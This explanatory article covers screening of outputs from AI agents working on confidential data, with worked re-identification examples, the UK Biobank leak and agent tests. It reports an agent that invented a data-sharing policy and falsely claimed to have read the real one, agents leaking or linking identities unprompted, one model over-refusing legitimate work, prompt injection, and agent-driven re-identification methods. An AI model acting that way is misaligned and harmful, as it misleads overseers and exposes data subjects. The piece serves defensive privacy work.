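# Output screening for AI agents that analyse restricted or confidential data

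## What is output screening, and why do AI analysts need it?

Output screening means checking results before they leave a place where someone has analysed confidential records. The checker approves, alters or refuses each result. The aim is to prevent anyone who receives a result from learning which record belongs to whom, or a confidential fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. Learning either is called a disclosure, and statisticians call the work of preventing it output statistical disclosure control. They do this for restricted data, such as health records, tax files, business surveys and private conversations, which people may analyse only under certain conditions. AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs and choose their next step from the results, now do some of this analysis. An AI analyst is an AI agent that reads restricted data,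 or runs code on them, and reports what it finds.

Suppose outside researchers ask an AI analyst at a hospital which patients respond badly to a certain drug. The agent works inside the hospital's closed computing system, on records from which the hospital has already removed the names. Its draft report holds a table, a paragraph of text and the script that produced the figures, and all of it must pass a check before the researchers can read it. The table looks like this (the numbers, like the case, are invented):

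| Age | Patients on the drug | Bad reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 96 | 5 |
| 40–64 | 188 | 14 |
| 65–84 | 124 | 14 |
| 85 and over | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row is a problem because it shows that all four of the oldest patients reacted badly. Anyone who knows that an 87-year-old neighbour takes this drug at this hospital now knows that the neighbour reacted badly.

The paragraph of text illustrates the pattern with a retired organ-builder in her late eighties who went into liver failure in her second week of treatment. The agent left out her name, but in a small town her age and trade are enough to identify her. The script can also identify a patient, though it looks harmless because it contains instructions rather than results. The agent found a mistyped dose and wrote a line correcting it for one patient, listed by hospital number, with a comment on why she was taking the drug. Anyone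 with access to the hospital's index can look up the number.

A checker could merge the two oldest age bands (128 patients, 18 reactions), remove the organ-builder and delete the line with the hospital number. Each change makes the output less useful. The merged table hides the possibility that very old patients do badly on the drug, which a doctor would want to know, and the shortened script no longer reproduces the figures. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes the whole field as this trade-off between risk and usefulness, since one could eliminate the risk by withholding everything if usefulness did not matter.

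### Kinds of disclosure

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for producers of official statistics in Britain, defines disclosure broadly as learning anything new from released data about another person, a firm or another body. Statisticians divide disclosure into narrower types.

Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control For Survey Data*, says identity disclosure occurs when an intruder can link a known individual to an element of the output, as when a reader recognises the organ-builder. Attribute disclosure occurs when the intruder can work out the value of a confidential attribute for a particular person, as the neighbour did from the bottom row of the table without knowing which of the four records belonged to the 87-year-old. The inference need not be certain. If nine out of ten patients had reacted badly, the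 neighbour would have had only a strong suspicion. Some writers classify such cases separately as inferential disclosure, but *The future of statistical disclosure control* rejects the distinction, arguing that every disclosure involves error.

The bottom row is also a case of small-group disclosure, in which a fact about every member of a small group, such as four patients, a family or the staff of one ward, reveals something about each of them. SESRIC, a statistical centre that publishes a textbook on confidentiality, also counts households and businesses among the units that a release can identify. For example, if a county has only one cement works, a table of sales by industry and county reveals that firm's turnover. Canada's Statistics Act, quoted in the online guide *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, protects businesses and organisations as well as individuals.

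Some restricted data would be dangerous to release even if they described no one. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control for data on viruses. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest level would cover data such as measurements of which changes make a potentially pandemic virus spread more easily among humans. Screening has to keep in both the substance of such data and any AI model trained on them, so the proposal would bar researchers from exporting the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the most hazardous material.

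### Secure environments and the Five Safes

The hospital's closed system is a secure environment, which British health researchers usually call a trusted research environment. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an arrangement in which approved users bring their code to the data instead of taking records away, and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. An output is anything that leaves the environment, such as a table, figure, summary, program, log or trained model.

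Most such environments organise their rules under the Five Safes, a framework that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics. The framework's own site, *The Five Safes*, sets it out as questions, which the hospital would answer roughly as follows:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? An ethics board has approved the drug study.
- Safe people: can the hospital trust the users? They have had training and signed a contract.
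- Safe data: is there a disclosure risk in the data themselves? The hospital has removed names and addresses.
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes? The system has no open connection to the internet.
- Safe outputs: are the results free of disclosure? Someone checks the table, the paragraph and the script.

A companion page, *Using the Five Safes*, assigns projects, people and settings to managerial control, and data and outputs to statistical control. It says that a system can be judged acceptable only by considering all five together. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the British government built its July 2026 guidance on human genomic data around the Five Safes framework.

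A table can still identify people after a hospital has removed the names from its data. A name is a direct identifier, a value that identifies someone by itself. Age, postcode and occupation are quasi-identifiers, which identify someone in combination when few other people share the same values. A recipient can match that combination to a named person using side information, which is whatever the recipient already knows or can look up. Statisticians call this linkage. A secure environment makes the problem worse in one respect, because data in a closed setting can be far more detailed than anything a hospital would publish, and that detail can carry over into the outputs.

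A statistics office also can't solve the problem by borrowing the methods it uses for its own publications, because those methods suit tables that are designed in advance and produced in bulk. Researchers select, transform and interpret data in ways that nobody can list beforehand. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) reports that output screening became a separate practice because people recognised this difference. The Office for National Statistics wrote a set of rules for research outputs in the 2000s, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, adopted them as best practice after an expert review.

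In April 2026, UK Biobank, a research charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, learned that sellers on a Chinese consumer marketplace were offering its participants' records, without names. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's account in June. The records had come from the charity's secure platform, whose access policies followed the Five Safes, and the contract with researchers forbade anyone to take them out. But researchers could download their own results, and nobody screened the downloads for individual participants' records. In one instance, a postgraduate outside the approved project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The committee believes that nobody bought the data, though it relied heavily on what the institutions told it.

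UK Biobank closed the platform. Its notice to users, *UKB-RAP* (2026), set out a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, then a manual check with limited capacity, and then an automated one by early 2027. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) described the phased reopening as still to come. The oversight committee expects that with output checks in place such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is believable for this sort of theft, since a file with half a million rows is about the easiest thing for a checker to stop, but the bottom row of the hospital's table would be harder to stop.

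### What changes when the analyst is an AI agent

People, not AI agents, took the UK Biobank data. Agents change the problem in several ways, most obviously by increasing the amount of output to check. UK Biobank already expected manual checks to be very resource-intensive when all its researchers were human. An agent can produce twenty versions of an analysis in the time a person needs for one, each with its own table and script, and someone has to review whatever it sends out.

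Human analysts mostly ask to take out tables, charts and model estimates, for which checkers have rules. A language model also routinely writes prose around its numbers, often with examples of individual cases. Minimum counts do not apply to a sentence about an organ-builder, even though such a rare occupation could identify the person. UK Biobank gives a rare occupation and the free text of clinical notes as its examples of indirectly identifying information, and withholds both from researchers. An AI analyst that reads clinical notes works directly with this kind of information.

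The "safe people" part of the framework also depends on accountability. The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* refers to trained and authorised researchers. Canada's Act binds people who have sworn an oath. After the April incident, UK Biobank banned investigators and institutions, and Britain's data protection regulator opened a criminal enquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence. An agent cannot lose its career or go to prison. The person who set it to work can still be held accountable, but may not have read what it did. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) makes the related point that ordinary software mostly stays within behaviour specified in advance, whereas an agent composes its actions as it goes and may disclose data unintentionally.

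The last change is that confidential data can escape before the agent finishes its report. Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so an agent built on one sends the company whatever it reads. Every prompt is then a release of data, and checking the finished report comes too late. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, note that data agreements often forbid sending records to these companies, even where they let researchers keep the records on their own machines. Researchers can instead run a model locally, show an outside model only descriptions of the data or made-up records, or use a server that the data's owner has approved. Even with a local model, confidential facts can escape through channels other than the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agents that work with data, list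 the agent's queries, intermediate results, notes in memory and messages to other agents.

Failures have three sources, and a remedy for one may not work for another. First, the analyst may make a mistake, as the hospital's agent did when it chose its example. Second, a recipient may combine results to learn something confidential, even though the analyst did nothing wrong. If one month's report counts 412 patients and 37 bad reactions, and the next counts the same patients plus one newcomer and 38 reactions, anyone who knows who the newcomer is can tell that he had a bad reaction. Third, someone else may steer the analyst. A user with a stolen login can ask it for records outright, and an outsider can plant text in a document that the agent will read and follow as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. To catch honest errors, a checker can look for known kinds of mistake, but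 it has to assume that a steered agent will disguise the data it is leaking.

### Tests of AI analysts

Nixon and colleagues, most of them at University College London, tested whether AI analysts are good enough at one laborious job to be worth having inside a secure environment. Before researchers can analyse a long-running survey, they must recode answers, merge waves and build usable variables. The team used *Next Steps*, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written and reviewed its preparation scripts, from which the team built RRBench, a benchmark with 20 tasks and 102 variables. An agent received the raw files, a description of the variables and detailed instructions, then wrote and ran code in the statistical language R without human help. The team tried eight models small enough for a good personal computer, three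 times on each task, and compared the resulting datasets with the human ones cell by cell.

Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google DeepMind, had the best average task completion, at 87.9%. This is the average share of a task's variables that the model got right, with a categorical variable counted as right if at least 95% of its cells matched. The model got every variable right in 75% of its tasks. A post by the same researchers for DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data, does not distinguish between these measures when it describes the tasks as completed "up to 87.9% of the time". The result is still strong for a model that can run without sending any records off the premises.

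Weaker models made "silent errors", in which the script ran without a warning and the data looked sensible. One model, Ministral 3 14B, coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. In a simple regression, the estimated difference in income between people who had been in paid work at 19 and those who had not went from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The paper warns about false findings, but such errors also matter for output screening. If an agent miscodes missing values as real ones, a group may pass a check on minimum size even though it contains real data for only a handful of people.

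RRBench measured accuracy, not disclosure, so it shows that local AI analysts are useful but not that their outputs are safe to release. The people who run secure environments are cautious. UK LLC, which links British cohort studies to administrative records, stated in its May 2026 policy that researchers may not bring pre-trained models into its environment under any circumstances, or take any AI model out. The RRBench paper, which came out two months later and has an author who works at UK LLC, recommends that such environments consider hosting these models themselves.

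The available evidence on leaks comes from outside research data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart. The agents did routine office work, with nobody attacking them, using simulated email, calendars, files and databases. Their tasks were bringing new employees on board, handling refunds and drawing aggregate figures from confidential sales data. Where suitable, the testers told them to follow guidelines on what they could share. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three unnamed models, making 660 runs in all. For every task, the testers wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no conditions covering whether the agent had done the job and whether it had handled the data properly. Another language model marked the results.

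| Model | Runs meeting every safety condition (Singapore / Korea) | Runs fully safe and fully correct (Singapore / Korea) | Share of safety conditions met (Singapore / Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed weights | 57% / 35% | 39% / 8% | 84% / 79% |
| B: larger, open weights | 36% / 14% | 14% / 3% | 70% / 60% |
| C: smaller, open weights | 14% / 3% | 2% / 0% | 64% / 60% |

Even the best model broke at least one data-handling condition in over two fifths of Singapore's runs. There are reasons not to read the table as a leak rate for AI analysts. The institutes attribute the gap between their figures to differences in set-up and in the software around the models, so the percentages describe whole systems and not models alone. Humans re-marked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the marking model on safety 18% of the time. One common error was that the marking model counted an agent's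 access to sensitive information as a violation even when the agent had disclosed none of it. In Korea, 82% of Model C's safety conditions never came into play because it failed before reaching the step at which it could leak data, so the last column makes it look safer than it was. The test dates from January 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

The conditions also concerned things a marker can recognise on sight, such as a password in an email or a colleague's medical detail in a message. A table row showing four reactions among four patients would probably have passed, because no single entry in it looks like a secret. The exercise is therefore of little use for understanding statistical disclosure.

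Some agents leaked data when nobody was trying to make them, either because they did not recognise that it was sensitive or because they put their own reading of the task above the instructions. One agent, which was supposed to consult a data-sharing policy before sharing customers' details, got an error when it tried to open the file. It invented a policy, followed it, and reported that it had read the real one. A hospital that relies on written instructions to stop its AI analyst disclosing confidential data would get no warning from such a report, which is a good reason to put the check somewhere the agent does not control.

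## Why do rare combinations of attributes identify people?

Such a check has to recognise descriptions that identify someone without naming them. A program can find a hospital number by its format, but the organ-builder's age and trade identify her only in combination. Simple counting shows how often combinations of ordinary facts identify someone.

Take a town of 20,000 people and a file that gives each resident's age (80 values), sex (2), occupation (50) and ethnic group (10). The four attributes allow 80 × 2 × 50 × 10 = 80,000 combinations, or cells, which is four times the number of residents. Suppose for now that everyone is equally likely to fall into any cell, and pick one resident. Each of the other 19,999 misses her cell with probability 1 − 1/80,000, so the probability that all of them miss it is

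(1 − 1/80,000)^19,999 ≈ e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78.

About 78% of the town would be alone in their cells, and anyone who knew the four facts about one of these people could find their record. Without occupation, there are only 1,600 cells, with an average of 12.5 people in each. The chance of being alone falls to e^(−12.5), or about four in a million, so probably nobody in a town this size would be alone in a cell.

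Some combinations of attributes are more common than others. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the formula for how this affects uniqueness. Someone whose combination has probability p is unique among n people with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). If one person in 2,000 has your combination, a town of 20,000 should have about ten people with it, and your chance of being the only one is less than one in 10,000. If one person in 200,000 has it, your chance is 90%.

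Now suppose that nine tenths of the town belong to one ethnic group and the rest divide equally among the other nine. The majority has 18,000 people in 8,000 cells, and 11% of them are alone in their cell. The minorities have 2,000 people in 72,000 cells, and 97% of them are alone. The share for the whole town drops from 78% to 19%, but just over half of the exposed people now belong to the minorities, who make up a tenth of the population.

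### How many people are unique?

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, applied this counting to the United States. Hospital datasets without names often included each patient's sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode). For $20, Sweeney bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed the same three facts with each voter's name and address. The register had 54,805 voters, and there were 365,000 possible combinations of the three facts. If the voters were spread evenly across those combinations, about 86% of them would share theirs with no other voter. Sweeney estimated that the three facts probably made 87% of people in the whole country unique.

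The 87% figure comes from a rough rule. Sweeney had 1990 census counts for broad age bands in each ZIP code. The band from 19 to 24, for example, allows 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If no more than 4,380 people of that age lived in a ZIP code, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise none of them. But if 4,380 people had combinations assigned at random, only 37% would have one that nobody else shared, so the rule can overcount badly.

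*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) uses finer counts from the 2000 census, which give the number of men and women of each single year of age in each area. It assumes that births fall evenly over the 365 days of the year and calculates how many people would share their birth date with no one else of the same sex in their area.

| Known besides sex | With ZIP code | With county |
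|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% unique | 0.0% unique |
| Year and month of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |

The same method gave 61% for 1990, compared with Sweeney's 87%. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected the older census tables, though Sweeney's counting rule would account for at least some of it. Under either estimate, leaving a full date of birth in a file is very risky. Leaving only the year is much safer, but the protection varies with age because exposure rises quickly after 50. Sex, county and full birth date place 43.6% of all Americans, and 63% of those over 60, in a group of five or fewer.

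To put a name to a unique record, an intruder also needs a register that lists the person. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that Sweeney's team tried this step on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names. Some 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names after allowing for nicknames.

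Records of behaviour identify people more easily than demographic records do, because every place and time is one more attribute. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position only to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points, chosen at random from someone's record, singled out 95% of people, a share known in the field as "unicity". In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues found that four purchases singled out 90% of 1.1 million credit-card holders, and that knowing the price raised the risk by 22% on average. According to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), women in the card data were 1.2 times as prone to being unique as men, and people with high incomes 1.7 times as prone as those with low ones, perhaps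 because they visited a wider variety of shops.

*Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) points out that unicity is only a new name for uniqueness, and that it assumes what the attacker knows. It does, but that knowledge can be easy to get. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how three tweets by an Australian state politician, each placing him at a railway station on a given day, were enough to find his travel card in a public release of transport data. The first two tweets had already narrowed the candidates to his card and one other.

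The other objection was that high unicity comes from small datasets, and that in a whole country everyone would have a double. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this by measuring unicity in increasingly large samples of phone records from a million people. With three known points, unicity fell only from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double, which makes unicity fall as fast as possible. Starting from the result for 200,000 people with two known points, the method predicts 30% unicity among a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

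Farzanehfar and colleagues use a model to estimate that four points from a person's movements would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. Under mild assumptions, they prove lower bounds of 22% with four points and 87% with five. Local habits also affect the share. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen.

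### Unique in the sample or in the population?

Statisticians call a record a sample unique if no other record in the dataset has the same combination of attributes, and a population unique if nobody else in the population has it. A sample unique may still fit many people outside the dataset. *A smoothing model for sample disclosure risk estimation* (2007) uses two measures of disclosure risk. The first, τ₁, is the number of sample uniques that are also population uniques. The second, τ₂, is the expected number of correct matches if an intruder links each sample unique to a random person in the population who fits it.

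Suppose a survey covers 2,000 of the 20,000 people in the evenly spread town:

| Attributes in the survey | Sample uniques | Also unique in the town (τ₁) | Expected correct matches (τ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnic group | 573 | 0 | 51 |
| The same and occupation | 1,951 | 1,558 | 1,747 |

In the first row, an intruder who finds a match is usually wrong, and anyone the intruder names can plausibly deny it. The second row shows that this protection fails when the file gains just one more attribute, although some statisticians and companies have cited it to argue that incomplete data are safe.

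An intruder does not normally have the population counts needed to tell one situation from the other, but Rocher and colleagues showed that a sample can be enough to estimate them. Their model estimates how common each value of each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. It then uses these estimates to compute p for any combination, including ones that never occur in the sample. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys. Even when the model was trained on only 1% of the records, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. When it put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, the prediction that they were unique was wrong about one time in fifteen.

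In the 1990s, Sweeney picked out the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Under the paper's model, Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on those three attributes, and Sweeney had a 77% chance of having found the right man. The second number is higher because a guess between two candidates is right half the time. If the file had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. Under the same model, 15 demographic attributes are enough to make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The paper's abstract applies this figure to "Americans", although the calculation covers only Massachusetts.

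The distinction helps a hospital less than it helps a survey office. The neighbour in the earlier example already knew that the 87-year-old was a patient taking the drug, and anyone who knows that a person is in the data can identify them if they are unique in it. Nobody can plausibly deny being in a census, since it aims to cover everyone. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) calls the underlying risk of data published for single blocks "alarmingly high" because so many people are unique at that level.

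### Searching for the combinations

Here is an example table from Sweeney's paper, with each full birth date cut to the year and identical records put together:

| Record | Race | Sex | Born | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Black | M | 1965 | 02141 | short of breath; chest pain |
| 3, 4 | Black | F | 1965 | 02138 | hypertension; hypertension |
| 5, 6 | Black | F | 1964 | 02138 | obesity; chest pain |
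| 7 | White | M | 1964 | 02138 | chest pain |
| 8 | White | F | 1965 | 02139 | hypertension |
| 9, 10 | White | M | 1964 | 02139 | obesity; short of breath |
| 11, 12 | White | M | 1967 | 02138 | chest pain; chest pain |

A filter that inspects one field at a time finds no unique value in the four columns before the diagnosis. Six of the twelve patients are white, five are women, and even the rarest birth year and ZIP code each occur twice, but only one patient is a white woman. No list of forbidden values would have caught her, because neither "white" nor "female" belongs on such a list. The filter would also miss record 7.

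Sweeney concluded that values must be examined in combination and against the whole population. For example, if only two black women live in an Illinois ZIP code, a record that gives race, sex and ZIP code narrows one of them down to two people, even in a large file of Illinois residents.

A thorough check therefore has to try combinations of columns, and their number grows quickly, from 15 for four columns to more than a billion for thirty. *A recursive search algorithm for statistical disclosure assessment* (Manning, Haglin and Keane, 2008) describes SUDA2, a faster version of the Special Uniques Detection Algorithm. It looks for minimal sample uniques, which are combinations of values that occur in only one record and stop being unique if any value is dropped. Once the search has found that "white, female" is unique, it can skip "white, female, born 1965", which must also be unique.

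Record 8 has four minimal uniques, each of two values: white and female; white and born in 1965; female and in 02139; and born in 1965 and in 02139. Record 7 has only two, each of three values, such as white, born in 1964 and in 02138. The remaining ten records have none. SUDA would rank record 8 as riskier than record 7. A record scores higher when it takes fewer fields to make it unique and when more combinations of fields do so, according to the PyPI page for *suda*, a free Python version. This makes sense because an acquaintance is more likely to know two facts about someone than three.

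The score is calculated from the sample, so it has to be related to the population. The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) does this with a measure called DIS, which is the number of sample uniques divided by the number of people in the population who share their combinations. For the survey with occupation in the imaginary town, DIS is about 0.82. The Python library assumes 0.1 unless the user supplies a figure. An AI analyst that used this default would rank the records sensibly but could greatly understate how exposed they all were.

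### k-anonymity and its gaps

The standard remedy for uniqueness is to make every record share its combination of attributes with others. A table is k-anonymous if each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others, so that linkage leads to a group of at least k people. Deleting records 7 and 8 would make Sweeney's table 2-anonymous. Coarsening the data can also make a table k-anonymous, for example by replacing ages with age bands or ZIP codes with counties.

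This guarantee does not prevent attribute disclosure, since everyone in a group may share the same sensitive attribute, as the hospital's four oldest patients did. Records 3 and 4 belong to two black women who cannot be told apart, but both have hypertension, and the two men in records 11 and 12 both have chest pain. A larger k makes such agreement less likely but does not rule it out. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) gives the example of ten men of the same age and ethnic background in one ZIP code who all have cancer. The threshold rules that checkers apply to tables, which forbid very small cells, do not prevent this kind of disclosure either.

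The other gap is that k-anonymity requires removing more detail as attributes accumulate. With age, sex and ethnic group, the imaginary town had 12.5 people per cell. Suppose a researcher also wants occupation, in ten broad categories instead of fifty. Keeping an average of 12.5 people per cell means replacing single years of age with ten-year bands, since 8 × 2 × 10 × 10 is again 1,600. Adding another attribute with ten values would mean having to remove age altogether. Because 12.5 is only an average, rare combinations need more coarsening than common ones.

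Making records of behaviour k-anonymous usually removes too much detail. A location trace has hundreds of attributes, and de Montjoye and colleagues found in both papers that making times and places coarser gave little protection. Rocher and colleagues add that finding the least damaging way to make a table k-anonymous is a very hard computing problem.

### Linkage by AI agents

Linking records to people used to take skill and patience, because someone had to write a matching program or compare a search history with a phone book by hand. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents remove that obstacle, starting with two well-known cases.

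The first was the Netflix Prize, a competition for which Netflix released its customers' film ratings without their names. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov published a method for finding a person's record from a few ratings known from elsewhere. It gives more weight to rarely watched films and tolerates small errors in scores and dates. Ko and colleagues drew three samples of 1,000 users from the data. For each user they took between two and eight ratings, changed half of the scores by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. They gave an agent these altered ratings and the 1,000 records, with no web access and only general instructions to compare films, scores and dates.

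| Ratings known | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

The paper compares GPT-5's 79.2% with 56.0%, the older method's result when it tolerates dates up to 14 days apart. A fairer comparison is with the 60.2% it reached with a tolerance of 21 days, because the dates were up to 21 days out. GPT-5 still clearly beats that result, but Claude 4.5 does not. According to Ko and colleagues, Claude often left several possible candidates where GPT-5 used weaker clues to separate them. The task is also much easier with a pool of 1,000 people than it would be with a full customer list. With four or more ratings, the older method was already very good, so the agents' main advantage is that nobody has to write a program.

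In the second case, the agent had no list of candidates. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues used another model to remove histories in which people seemed to have searched for their own names, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history, guessed at the person's work and whereabouts, and searched the web for someone who fitted. Although the logs were twenty years old, it produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate by hand from public evidence. One user had searched for things related to a specialised profession, local institutions and certain venues. Each of these details fitted many people, but only one person fitted them all. The researchers had chosen promising histories, so ten out of 40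 can't be taken as the rate for search histories in general.

In both cases the agent had orders to find someone. An AI analyst in a secure environment usually has an innocent task, so the third experiment, a benchmark called InferLink, is closer to its situation. Each test gives an agent two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without. Exactly one person appears in both and can be identified from five shared attributes. There are 60 such pairs, each used with three requests. The first is an ordinary, harmless business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second is to find anyone who appears in both tables, and the third is to find a particular customer.

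Under the harmless wording, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 77% of cases, o4-mini (an older OpenAI model) in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. No model refused. When the request named a target, the figures rose to 98%, 72% and 85%. The harmless questions required the agent to use both tables, and a match is hard to overlook with only ten rows in each, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to results on large files. The concern for a hospital is that an agent may work out who somebody is as a by-product of joining two files, then mention it in its report because it seems helpful.

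Ko and colleagues then told the agents not to use shared attributes to link the tables, to refuse requests to identify individuals, and to offer aggregate results instead. The table shows how often the agents still linked the tables and how well they did the task, scored from 0 to 1.

| Request and model | Linked, before → after | Task score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
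| Harmless, GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Harmless, Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Named target, o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Named target, GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Named target, Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

For harmless work, this is a good trade-off. Claude's score fell sharply in the last row because it refused too much, including legitimate comparisons between the tables. But an instruction to the analyst doesn't stop a recipient from running their own agent on the finished output.

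Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, measured what such a recipient could do with location data. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and, where there was one, real workplace, adding errors, gaps and invented leisure stops. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then analysed each trace in stages. They took the phone's location at night as the home and its location on working days as the workplace, and turned both into addresses. They checked a federal register to see whether the home was a house or a block of flats. If the address looked promising, they searched directories, company websites and social media for a resident who also fitted the workplace.

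The agents named 18 of the 43 people correctly and one wrongly. The researchers had searched the web themselves and found that 25 of the 43 were identifiable from public sources, so the agents identified 72% of those who could be identified. On average, each person took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. In a 2007 study, Krumm used an online phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Swiss traces were simulated and Switzerland has good public registers. Thees and colleagues also did not test how a human investigator would have done.

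Living in a large block of flats protected people through a form of k-anonymity, since the agents could stop at an address that dozens of residents shared. People in single-family houses with an entry in a public directory lacked this protection. The test in European data protection law is whether identification is reasonably likely by the means available, and data holders have long argued that it is not because of the effort involved. At these prices, someone could run a thousand traces for about $2,240. Checkers who used to pass rare combinations on the assumption that nobody would bother to trace them can no longer rely on that assumption.

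## How are tables, figures and statistics checked before release?

A checker who opens the hospital's table looks first for small numbers. Most secure environments have a threshold rule, which forbids releasing any count below a set minimum. UK LLC sets its minimum at ten people. Its page *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* applies the rule to tables, charts and text, and treats zero as a count below ten. The rule also covers percentages that stand for fewer than ten people, since a reader can often work out the count. For example, if 2% of 150 patients reacted badly, a reader can work out that three people did. Means, medians and standard deviations must also cover at least ten people.

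The hospital's table fails this rule twice, because it shows only four patients aged 85 and over and only five bad reactions among the under-40s. Merging the two oldest age bands would solve only the first problem. The table would pass if the hospital reported two bands, under 65 (284 patients, 19 reactions) and 65 and over (128 patients, 18 reactions).

*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) explains that three is the only minimum group size with a clear statistical justification. A figure about one person exposes that person. If a total covers two people, each can subtract their own value and learn the other's. With three, two of them would have to work together to expose the third. Most organisations choose five or ten because this leaves a margin of error and because two large groups are less likely than two small ones to differ by exactly one person. A higher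 minimum also helps when there are few possible answers. If three people rate a service from 1 to 5 and their average is 4.67, their ratings add up to 14, so they must be two fives and a four.

Even harmless small counts can cause trouble. Ritchie imagines a street poll in Cardiff that finds one supporter of independence who doesn't speak Welsh. Readers may think they know who that person is, and the organisation then has a complaint to answer even if they are wrong. The checker also has to establish what unit is being counted, since five census respondents from one family should count as one unit.

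### Groups in which everyone is the same

A threshold doesn't help when everyone in a group has the same value, like the ten men with cancer in the earlier example. Statisticians call this class disclosure. A zero can also cause it. In one of Ritchie's examples, none of the 51 people with only school qualifications is in the top quarter of earners, so anyone who knows that a person is in this group learns that their income is below the top quarter. UK LLC's rules would cover the ten men indirectly, because they forbid any small count that a reader can deduce, and a reader can deduce that the number of men without cancer is zero.

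Some zeros are harmless. A British table from 2002 shows that none of 2,624 workers aged 16 or 17 earned less than the minimum wage, but there was no minimum wage for people under 18 at the time. This is a structural zero, meaning that the definitions make any other number impossible. Ritchie adds "evidential" zeros, where another number is possible but everyone would expect zero, such as the number of 16-year-olds with a degree. A one in that cell would be riskier, because newspapers tend to report on teenage graduates and the person could be identified. A program can't distinguish harmless zeros from revealing ones without information about what the columns mean, so refusing all zeros is the simplest policy to automate.

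### Totals that one firm dominates

Tables that report sums of money need another check. Suppose four cement firms have turnovers of £80 million, £10 million, £6 million and £4 million, and a table gives only the total, £100 million. The second firm can subtract its own £10 million and conclude that the largest firm's turnover is at most £90 million, which is 12.5% above the true figure. The smallest firm can only put the limit at £96 million. The second-largest contributor can always make the closest estimate, so the standard test is based on that estimate.

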